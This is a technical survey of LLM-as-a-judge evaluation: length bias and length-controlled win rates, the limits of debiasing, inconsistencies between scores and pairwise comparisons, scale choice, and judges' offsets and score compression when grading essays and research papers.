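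Results also changed with the benchmark. Each pair in LLMBar has one clearly better answer and one that is superficially attractive. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on these pairs from 74% to 87%, a gain that remained significant after correction. Judging each pair in both orders significantly lowered three judges' accuracy, by 6.5 to 11.1 points, because verdicts that changed with the order became ties, and a tie is never correct on LLMBar.

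### The win rate at equal length

Another approach keeps the judge unchanged and corrects its verdicts afterwards. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The result is a win rate, which developers could raise by making their models wordier. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its normal answers from 50% to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

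Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, where m is the model, b the baseline and x the instruction:

P(m beats b on x) = logistic[(θm − θb) + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψm − ψb) × γx]

The logistic function is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the θ terms are the strengths of the model and the baseline. The coefficient φ is the effect of length for that pair. The tanh function flattens out for large differences in length, so each extra word matters less as the difference grows. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γx, which may affect one model more than the other.

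To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. Suppose a model's strength term is −0.4, its length term is +0.61, and the instruction term is zero. The judge picks its answer 55% of the time, but the corrected win rate is 40%.

The correction narrowed the baseline model's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Individual models' rankings changed a lot. For example, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%.

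Correcting for length also creates new ways to cheat. If a developer cuts a model's bad answers down to a few characters, the regression may attribute the losses to their shortness. Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4 answers and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large length effects, which lowered the rate only to 12.2%.

Variants of the method are now common. In August 2024 Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, added answer length and counts of headings, bold text and lists to the regression behind its rankings. The benchmark Arena-Hard-v2 has a built-in length control. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used this control to check a new training method. With the control applied, the training method's score on hard prompts fell from 20.40 to 17.30 but stayed ahead of two competing methods.

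### What verdicts alone cannot separate

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on such corrections. They consider a Bradley–Terry model in which every answer has its own quality and the judge adds a fixed bonus for a feature such as length. For example, the judge's verdicts might give two long and two short answers the apparent strengths below.

| Answer | Apparent strength | Quality if the length bonus is 0 | Quality if it is 1 | Quality if it is 2 |
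|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (long) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B (long) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C (short) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D (short) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Quality plus bonus is the same in all three cases, so they predict the same win rate for every pair. Yet A is the best answer in the first case, A and C tie in the second, and C is the best in the third. Collecting more verdicts would only make the estimates of apparent strength more precise. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. Changing the assumed bonus never worsened the fit, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

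Software that reports a single "debiased" ranking has to select one of these cases, usually with a prior, a built-in preference for small values. Xu and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that quality and length are unrelated. The software then removes, as bias, any part of apparent strength that goes with length, which includes real quality if longer answers are better.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval gives each model one strength for all 805 answers. Because the answers vary in length, its regression can separate the effect of length from the model's strength by comparing the model's relatively long answers with its relatively short ones. But it must assume that the long ones are not better for some other reason, such as being more complete. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption. Among answers to the same question, length and score had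 a median correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 for each of six judges. Yet one group of answer sheets was 2.3 times as long as another, and the two groups had almost the same average score (0.875 and 0.868). The judges were rewarding answers that covered more of the rubric, which tended to be longer.

Corrections to human votes have the same problem. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, concluded that its data could not show whether controlling for style removed bias or a useful sign of quality. When Arena announced *sentiment control*, a similar adjustment for positive tone, it warned that better answers may also tend to be more positive.

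Xu and colleagues found that correcting for style sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. On two sets of LLMBar pairs with misleadingly attractive answers, a correction for length and format raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human labels from 0.58 to 0.86 on one set and from 0.63 to 0.80 on the other. They had fitted this correction using human labels, which supply the missing information. Without such labels, correcting for length made rankings worse on two datasets where longer answers tended to be better. The share of the truly best items that the ranking identified fell from 0.52 to 0.43 on news summaries and from 0.58 to 0.52 on chatbot answers. In simulations, the correction became harmful once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending mainly on the strength of the bias and the number of answers.

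Strong judges may not need the correction. In a test where empty elaboration was unrelated to quality, the correction raised the share of the best answers that five cheaper judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found all the best answers without it, though each judged only one to three sets. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a slight bias toward shorter answers, did worse with the correction.

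Xu and colleagues offer two ways to get the missing information. One is to collect a few trusted verdicts, from people or a stronger judge, and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In their tests, no harmful correction passed this check when there were ten or more trusted verdicts, but even with 40, only 59% of the helpful ones passed.

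The other method is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. Because the versions are equal in quality, the verdicts directly measure the length bonus once each pair has been shown in both orders to remove the effect of position. Tripathi and colleagues' rewrites and Soumik's markdown pairs use the same idea.

This method works only if the rewriting leaves quality unchanged, which is hard to guarantee outside artificial examples. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs that researchers had generated to be better or worse, and the one meant to be better was almost always longer. When the researchers regenerated the outputs so that it was shorter, its win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The human judges may have been biased towards length, or the shorter versions may have lost useful analysis, but the study could not show which.

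## The same items scored alone and compared in pairs

A judge's scores and its direct comparisons often disagree, even when nobody has altered the answers' style. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using about 10,800 pairs of chatbot answers to questions from MT-Bench and the harder ArenaHard benchmark. Each judge scored every answer from 1 to 5 and compared the two answers in each pair in both orders. Contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

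The scores conflicted with the comparison on 23% to 37% of pairs, depending on the judge. The most troubling conflicts are reversals, in which the answer with the lower score wins the comparison. Reversals are only part of that 23% to 37%, which also includes pairs with equal scores and a clear winner, and pairs with different scores and a tied comparison.

Wang, Song and colleagues also checked whether each judge's comparisons fitted a single ranking. No ranking fits a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ties can also cause a contradiction, as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. The last two columns of the table give the share of sets of five answers with at least one contradiction.

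| Judge | Conflicts, whole-number scores | Conflicts, TrustJudge | Contradictory sets, standard comparison | Contradictory sets, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

Five answers form ten groups of three, and a single contradictory group makes the whole set count as contradictory. If the contradictions were scattered at random, only about 2% of groups of three would be contradictory for Llama 3.1 70B. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also measures severity, by counting the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

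### Which contradictions matter

Most of the contradictions in *TrustJudge* involved ties, and such contradictions need not be mistakes. Suppose items A, B and C deserve scores of 6.6, 6.3 and 6.0, and the judge can only detect gaps of half a point or more. It will call A and B a tie, call B and C a tie, and prefer A to C. These verdicts contradict one another, but each is reasonable for a judge that can't detect smaller gaps.

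Real cycles seem to be rare in newer judges. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models, including GPT-5.4-mini, compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. Cycles made up 0.0% of groups of three for every judge on both datasets. In 4% to 29% of groups, the verdicts were contradictory because two pairs tied but the third had a clear winner.

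Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistent verdicts on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts on a pair differ by the gap in strength between the items. With a gap of 0.1, the expected verdict is only 1.1 times as likely as its reverse, so a wrong verdict hardly affects the fitted strengths, whereas with a gap of 3 it is 20 times as likely, and a wrong verdict changes the ranking a lot.

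In an extreme case, Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders on only 22% of the readability pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the quarter of pairs farthest apart, but 0.25 with consistency on the closest quarter. Its correlation with the share of contradictory groups was −0.61, which was not significant with so few data points.

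This is reassuring if the ranked items differ widely, but Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when the leading models perform almost equally.

### What whole-number scores discard

Wang, Song and colleagues trace the conflicts between scores and comparisons to the coarse 1–5 scale. Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. Suppose it gives answer A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and answer B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, although the probabilities clearly favour A. If the judge then picks A in a direct comparison, the two methods conflict.

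TrustJudge, the proposed remedy, uses a scale from 1 to 100 and averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, averaging alone would give the two answers different scores, 4.4 and 3.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, conflicts fell from 23.3% to 17.1% with averaging on the 5-point scale, to 17.9% with the 100-point scale, and to 14.9% with the full method.

To compare two answers, TrustJudge adds up the probabilities of each outcome over the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance of winning and B 20% when A comes first, and A 40% and B 50% when B comes first. Under the usual rule, the two verdicts contradict each other and the result is a tie. TrustJudge picks A because its total is 110, compared with 70 for B.

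Contradictions fell much more than conflicts, partly because a method that rarely produces ties has fewer chances to produce contradictions involving them. Accuracy improved less. Agreement with human-checked verdicts rose from 72.1% to 78.9% for the smallest judge, but only from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama 3.1 70B.

TrustJudge's scores were hardly closer to the human-checked scores than the ordinary scores were. Its score was the closer of the two in 45% to 57% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Its published formula also makes every score 0.96 too low. To convert the 100-point average back to the 1–5 scale, it multiplies by 4/99, which turns a perfect 100 into 4.04 instead of 5. This error doesn't affect the conflict rate, which depends only on which score is higher.

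A judge may also leave most of a fine scale unused, as GPT-5 did in the study by Landesberg. When GPT-5 scored four answers to the same question, at least two tied for the top score 99% of the time, so the choice of the best answer was largely random. This problem was hard to see from the usual validation statistic, the correlation with reference scores across all answers, which was 0.47. Among answers to the same question, the correlation was only 0.27. The higher figure mostly reflected agreement about which questions every model had answered poorly.

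### Averages, most likely scores and reasoning

The choice between the average and the most likely score makes a large difference for some judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two using four judges, with and without a brief explanation before the score. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows how often pointwise scores on a 1–9 scale picked the better answer in RewardBench, a set of pairs with known winners. A tie counts as half right.

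| Judge | Most likely score, with explanation | Average, with explanation | Most likely score, no explanation | Average, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |

Much of the gain came from ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages picked the right answer in 72% of those. Extending the scale to 99 points did not help the most likely score, which then tied on 20% of pairs.

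Writing an explanation first reduces the benefit of averaging because it narrows the range of scores the judge is likely to give. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the possible scores fell from 10% of the scale to 4%, so averaging could add little. But explanations usually helped when the judges picked a winner in a direct comparison. Without one, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B, a small model trained for grading, fell from 75% to 33% on MT-Bench. All four judges date from 2024 or earlier, and a short explanation differs from the long reasoning of current models, so developers should test their own judge with and without explanations.

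These results concern which answer is better, but choosing between the most likely score and the average also changes how high the scores are. If a judge gives a 60% chance to a 9 and 40% to a 5, the most likely score is 9 and the average is 7.4. With a pass mark of 8, the answer passes on the most likely score and fails on the average. Averaging also tends to pull extreme scores towards the middle, since a judge that gives any probability to lower scores can't average the top mark. A pass mark set for one method is therefore not valid for the other.

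### The choice of scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the range of the scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All raters could use fractions, so the 0–5 scale was not necessarily coarser than the others.

The paper compares the average human score with the average model score using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and falls when one set is consistently higher or less spread out than the other.

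| Scale | All items | Women's ratings only | Men's ratings only | MT-Bench | STS-B (sentence similarity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.517 | 0.905 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 0.878 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.818 | 0.832 | 0.470 | 0.928 |

The 0–5 scale had the best overall agreement with people, but its lead over 0–100 was only 0.013. When Li and colleagues reran one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at four temperatures on the 0–100 scale, its agreement varied from 0.70 to 0.78. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, and 0–100 did best on STS-B.

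The weak overall result for 0–10 may come as much from the human raters as from the models. The six men agreed less with one another on that scale (0.836, against about 0.90 on the other two scales), and their agreement with the models dropped sharply. The six women agreed with one another as much on 0–10 as on 0–5, and their agreement with the models fell much less. So the data don't show that 0–5 is best for judges in general.

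Scores from different scales are not interchangeable. For example, dividing a score out of 100 by 20 doesn't reliably give the score that the same judge would have given out of 5. Li and colleagues converted each judge's scores to a common range and measured how well the judge agreed with itself across the three scales. Agreement averaged 0.96 on questions about moral choices but 0.74 on MT-Bench, where the criteria are looser.

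### Reviewing research papers

Academic peer review is a good setting for testing scores against comparisons, because papers have human scores and acceptance depends on a paper's absolute quality. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) used 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, chosen to cover the full range of reviewer scores from 1 to 10. The human standard was each paper's average reviewer score, and a paper needed at least 6 to count as accepted. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, read only titles and abstracts.

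In direct rating, the judge gave each paper a score from 1 to 10. In the comparative method, it chose the better of two papers, and each paper took part in ten comparisons on average. Huang and Zhou turned the results into Elo ratings, in which the winner takes points from the loser, and more of them when the win is unexpected. They then rescaled the ratings so that the lowest-rated paper received 1 and the highest-rated 10.

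| Measure | Direct rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with reviewers | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Average judge score minus reviewer score | +2.13 | +0.67 |
| Share of papers below 6 that the method rejected | 4.3% | 66.4% |
| Cohen's kappa for accept or reject | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The two methods ordered the papers about equally well, but the judge accepted nearly everything when it rated papers directly, scoring 97% of them between 6 and 8. It gave a 7 to one paper that all three reviewers had given a 1.

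Elo's much higher kappa may reflect where the cut falls rather than better decisions from comparison, because both methods used the same cut at 6 and their scores sit in different parts of the scale. Huang and Zhou therefore repeated the analysis with a separate cut for each method, placed so that the method rejected the same share of papers as reviewers had scored below 6.

Suppose reviewers reject three of five papers:

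| Paper | Reviewers | Direct rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reject | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| B | Reject | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| C | Reject | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| D | Accept | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| E | Accept | 8.0 | 10.0 |

With a cut at 6, direct rating accepts all five papers and gets two decisions right, while Elo rejects A, B and D and gets three right. The base rate of rejection is three in five, so each method should reject its three lowest papers. Direct rating's cut then moves to between 7.0 and 7.5, and it gets all five decisions right. Elo already rejected three papers, so its decisions stay the same. Direct rating ordered the papers better than Elo, but the cut at 6 was too low to show it.

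Huang and Zhou ran this control on all ICLR 2025 submissions. Of the 8,655 papers that were not withdrawn, 59.5% fell below 6. With the cutoff at 6, kappa was 0.004 for direct rating and 0.076 for Elo. When each method used its own base rate, kappa rose to 0.112 for direct rating but only to 0.079 for Elo. The difference between the methods was small but statistically significant, and direct rating used 3 judge calls per paper, compared with 12.5 for Elo.

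Elo's advantage at the fixed cutoff therefore came from where its scores fell on the scale. Much of that placement resulted from rescaling the ratings to run from 1 to 10, since pairwise comparisons alone don't set an absolute level.

On the 232 papers, averaging five direct ratings instead of using one raised the rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.48, which was higher than Elo's with the same number of calls. Kappa at the fixed cut stayed at 0.046, because averaging reduces noise but doesn't remove the offset.

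The control is a diagnostic. To use it as a remedy, a conference would have to know or estimate the reject rate in advance. The judge would still not be good enough to decide alone, because even after recalibration, direct rating was right on only 57.7% of papers, less often than a rule that rejected every paper.

The finding also doesn't prove that direct rating orders items better in general. Huang and Zhou ran the full set with only one small model from 2024, and their Elo ratings depended on the order of the comparisons, which a Bradley–Terry fit would have avoided. With Llama 3.3 70B as judge, neither method's ranking correlated usefully with the reviewers' scores. Landesberg's results with GPT-5 favor comparison, which recovered differences that tied scores had hidden. In that study, the judge compared answers to the same question, which is probably easier than comparing papers on unrelated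 topics.

The sample also affected the results. Elo's kappa at the fixed cut was 0.27 on the 232 papers but 0.08 on the full set, although the share of accepted papers was almost the same. The smaller sample contained many very good and very bad papers, whereas most real submissions were near the cut. A validation sample with an artificially wide range of quality will make a judge's pass-or-fail decisions look more reliable than they are.

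### Scores that depend on the company

Huang and Zhou also tried an intermediate method, in which the judge scored five papers together. In their original run, a sorting error put papers of similar quality in the same group. The paper with three scores of 1 shared a group with four others that reviewers had rated almost as low, and the judge gave it a 7. When they reran the method with random groups, the same paper received 5, 4 and 5. The rank correlation with reviewers' ratings rose from 0.16 to about 0.3 in single runs.

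Each paper's score depended on which other papers appeared with it, even though the scores looked absolute. Papers earlier in the prompt also tended to score higher. A developer who uses this format needs to randomise both the groups and the order within them.

### Comparing an output with synthetic references

A win means something different when the items being compared change from one batch to the next. Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, avoid this by comparing every output with the same set of reference texts, ordered by quality. For a news article, they ask a model to write the worst possible summary and the best possible one, as references 1 and 5. They then ask for summaries that fall between existing ones in quality until they have five.

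The judge compares the new summary with each reference and assigns probabilities to "better", "worse" and "similar". The score is a weighted sum over the five references:

score = Σ i × [P(better than reference i) − P(worse than reference i)]

A summary that is certain to beat references 1, 2 and 3 and lose to 4 and 5 scores 1 + 2 + 3 − 4 − 5 = −3. One that is certain to beat all five scores 15.

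Lawrence and colleagues tested the method on three sets of texts with human ratings. The table shows rank correlations with those ratings when Llama 3 8B is the judge. PairS ranks outputs by comparing them with one another.

| Texts | Ordinary pointwise scoring | PairS | Synthetic references |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Dialogue | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Stories | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

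The method roughly matched PairS overall while giving each output a score of its own. Adding references helped only slightly. The correlation on news summaries rose from 0.35 with two references to 0.37 with five and 0.38 with nine. Using the judge's probabilities mattered much more, since the correlation was only 0.09 when the judge instead gave a single sampled verdict for each reference. The method needs an extra judge call for every reference, plus a new set of references for each article and each quality being judged.

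Lawrence and colleagues did not test whether a threshold would work, although they present the method as a way to apply thresholds. They calculated the correlation separately for each article and averaged the results, so they never compared a score on one article with a score on another. The references for one article could be much stronger than those for another without affecting the average. The scale is also uneven. A summary scores −15 if it beats none of the references, and −13, −9, −3, 5 or 15 if it beats one, two, three, four or five. A threshold is easier to interpret if it is defined by a particular reference, such as "at least as good as reference 3".

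For the score to have a clear meaning, the references must rise steadily in quality. If reference 4 is worse than reference 3, a mediocre output can earn the larger reward for beating it. The references also need to cover the range of outputs under test, because a reference that all or none of the outputs beat doesn't help distinguish between them. The same problem affects rankings that compare every target with one fixed opponent. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that a badly chosen opponent could lower the correlation with human rankings by up to 0.30, which is comparable to the effect of changing the judge.

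People have to score the references to put them on the human scale, since the best summary a small model can write may deserve only a 3. Even then, the judge may not use those scores. Huang and Zhou also tried showing the judge three similar papers with their reviewer scores before it rated a new one, and its ratings were still 2.51 points too high on average. They attribute this to the narrow range of the reference papers' scores, none of which was above 8. The judge may also have ignored the reference scores, which had a correlation of only −0.12 with its ratings. For the paper that reviewers had given three 1s, the three references averaged 3.7, and the judge again gave a 7.

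## Twelve judges grading the same student essays

Huang and Zhou's judge scored research papers about two points too high. Measuring how much such offsets vary between judges requires many judges to grade the same work. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade the same student essays, using methods that education researchers had developed for human examiners.

Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the scores. The main dataset is 977 practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. An essay earns 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, on each of five competencies, for a maximum total of 1,000. Every judge graded every essay three times. Eleven of the judges also graded 1,400 English essays, 350 from each of four sets. The twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, did not grade these because its provider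 restricted access partway through the study.

The human scores are better for the English essays, which two trained raters scored independently. Each Portuguese essay has one published score from a correction website, with no record of who gave it. If those scores are too high or too low overall, all twelve Portuguese offsets are wrong by the same amount, but the differences between the judges stay the same.

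### Similar correlations, different levels

The table shows eight of the twelve judges. A negative offset means the judge gave lower scores than the human graders did. Quadratic weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scores that weights each disagreement by the square of its size.

| Judge | Offset, Portuguese (points out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores, Portuguese | Weighted kappa, Portuguese | Average offset, English (% of score range) |
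|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 | −21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 | −21.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 0.32 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 | −18.4 |

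The offsets span 219 points, from +30 to −189. For the same essays, the harshest and most lenient judges therefore differed by an average of more than one full 40-point step per competency. Yet all twelve correlations with the human scores lie between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who chose a judge by correlation would learn nothing about its offset. Weighted kappa falls when a judge is too harsh, but a kappa of 0.25 doesn't show whether the cause is an offset or a poor ranking, or whether the scores are too high or too low.

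On the English essays, the two trained raters' average scores differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the highest and lowest judges' averages differed by 15% to 33% of it. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the two most extreme of eleven judges against a single pair of people. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the judges' offsets still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

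An offset measured on one task may not apply to another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge in Portuguese, but in English its scores were below the human raters' by 19% of the scoring range. The language, the rubric and the human raters all differed between the two collections, so the cause is unclear. The rubric alone can have a large effect. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score on the Portuguese essays instead of five, the offsets moved by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the rubric mostly preserved the order of the judges from harsh to lenient in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89), but much less in English (0.56).

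### Do offsets change which judge looks best?

Developers often pick the judge that agrees best with human scores, but an offset lowers weighted kappa, the measure of agreement. To test whether this leads developers to the wrong judge, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offsets on half of the Portuguese essays, subtracted them from its scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by weighted kappa with and without the correction.

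Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was only 0.029 on the kappa scale. When Sunkavalli shuffled the corrections among the judges at random, the largest swap had to exceed 0.107 to be distinguishable from chance. The preregistered test therefore found no evidence that offsets distort the choice of judge, although it could have missed any effect smaller than about 0.11.

This null result concerns the ranking of judges. Students wrote all the essays, so the study could not rank graded models or detect target-specific bias.

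### The reliability of one score

Every judge graded every Portuguese essay three times, so Sunkavalli could split the variance in the scores into the components below. The last column shows how each component counts when the essays answer the same exam prompt.

| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total | Role for essays on the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam prompt | 836 | 3.5% | None, since it is the same for all the essays |
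| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% | Signal |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% | Absolute error only |
| Judge × prompt | 245 | 1.0% | Absolute error only |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | Relative and absolute error |
| Repeat runs | 1,877 | 7.8% | Relative and absolute error |

The judge component is the variance of the offsets. The judge × prompt component is also a kind of offset, because it raises or lowers all of a judge's scores on one prompt together. The judge × essay component covers disagreements about particular essays.

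These components give the reliability of a single score from a single judge. The sums are this reference's calculation and do not appear in the audit:

relative: 13,716 / (13,716 + 3,471 + 1,877) = 13,716 / 19,064 = 0.72

absolute: 13,716 / (19,064 + 4,048 + 245) = 13,716 / 23,357 = 0.59

The first figure applies to ranking essays graded by one judge, and the second applies to a score used on its own. The standard deviation is √5,348, or 73 points, for the relative error and √9,641, or 98 points, for the absolute error.

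Repeating the grading helps only a little. With unlimited repeats, the last component disappears and the two coefficients rise to 0.80 and 0.64. Most of what remains is the judge's disagreement with the other judges, which is the same in every run. On the English essays, Sunkavalli compared the average of three runs with one trained rater's scores. The best judge's error was larger than a second trained rater's on three of the four sets, and nearly twice as large on one of them (3.54 points against 1.88).

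As in Kishore's simulation, these coefficients measure how well the judges agree with each other, not with people. A relative reliability of 0.72 means that single scores from two of these judges should correlate at roughly 0.72, well above the judges' correlations with the human scores. The judges may share a bias, or the human scores may be noisy. The English essays suggest that noise is part of the explanation. On these essays, the best judge for each set correlated at 0.51 to 0.69 with one human rater, and the two human raters correlated at 0.62 to 0.77 with each other.

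### Compression and regression to the mean

A judge's offset can differ between good and bad essays. On average, the judges scored 62 points above the human scores on the fifth of the Portuguese essays that humans rated lowest, and 216 points below them on the fifth that humans rated highest. Score compression would produce this pattern, but noise in the human scores can produce it too.

Suppose 100 essays all deserve 600, but a careless examiner gives half of them 500 and the other half 700. A perfect judge gives every essay 600. If we sort the essays by the examiner's scores, the judge will appear to score the "weak" half 100 points too high and the "strong" half 100 points too low, because we used the examiner's mistaken scores both to group the essays and to check the judge. This effect is called regression to the mean.

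The solution is to sort the essays by the first examiner's scores and measure the judge's error against a second, independent examiner's scores. In the example, the second examiner's mistakes are unrelated to the sorting, so that examiner's scores average 600 in both halves and the apparent compression disappears. If the judge really scores weak essays too high and strong ones too low, the compression remains.

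Sunkavalli could run this check only on the English essays, since only they had two raters. The four sets gave three different results:

- On two sets, all eleven judges compressed the scale. The median effect was 0.72 points on a set whose scores span 5 points, and 3.28 points on one whose scores span 12.
- On another set, there was no compression.
- On the last set, which consists of long narratives, the effect ran the other way. The median judge stretched the scale by 2.04 points out of 25.

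Compression is therefore real, but it depends on the task as well as the judge. The Portuguese figures of +62 and −216 are upper limits on its size, because some of that pattern must come from noise in the human scores.

### Other essays, and a stretched gap

The compression was more uniform in a larger set of newer judges. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), 18 open-weight models graded 1,000 English essays from 1 to 6. Scores of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97% of the models' scores, compared with 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had scored 1.

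Regression to the mean affects those two averages, but it can't explain how narrow the models' scores were overall. The median model's scores had 0.62 times the standard deviation of the human scores. Human scores are more spread out than true quality because they include the raters' errors. Agreement between human raters on this collection is about 0.745. If we treat that figure as the reliability of the human scores, an error-free judge's scores would still have about √0.745, or 0.86, times the standard deviation of the human scores.

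The offsets, by contrast, differed in direction, ranging from −0.49 points for gpt-oss-20b to +0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K2.6 had an offset of −0.01 but compressed the scale like the others, so an average error near zero does not mean the individual scores are right.

Rangel and Davalos also traced some of the compression to essay length. People gave longer essays much higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between length and score, while the median model's correlation was 0.42. The median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. Judges that favour long chatbot answers may still reward length less than school examiners do.

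*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) directly measured the slope of judges' scores against human scores on 258 essays from ELLIPSE, a collection of writing by English learners. Two raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, and the human score was the average of the two, rounded to a whole number. The judges were three ordinary language models and two versions of Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The judges' scores rose by 0.29 to 0.44 points for each point of human score.

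Predicting one human rater's score from the other's gave a slope of 0.50, but comparing the judges' slopes of 0.29 to 0.44 with that figure understates the gap between them and human raters. If the two raters are equally noisy, a slope of 0.50 means that half the variance in each rater's scores is error. Averaging two raters' scores halves the error variance, so predicting a third human rater's score from the average would give a slope of about 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. That is a fairer comparison for the judges, although it is approximate because the average was rounded.

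The ELLIPSE judges were also too harsh, by 0.77 to 1.28 points. Raising every score by one point increased their exact agreement with the human standard from 13–30% to 47–60%, about the rate at which the two raters agreed with each other (51%). Rao and Callison-Burch chose this shift on the same essays they tested it on, so their estimate of the improvement is optimistic. The shift left the slopes almost unchanged, so the whole gain came from fixing the offset.

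Judges can also exaggerate differences. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade pairs of code samples from 1 to 5 for usefulness. Each pair contained the hard-to-read output of a decompiler (a program that reconstructs source code from a finished program) and the same code after a language model had added clearer names and comments. A human volunteer who did not know the study's hypotheses graded 20 of the same pairs.

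| Grader | Decompiler output | Improved code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 3.00 | 4.25 | +1.25 |
| Judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | +3.45 |

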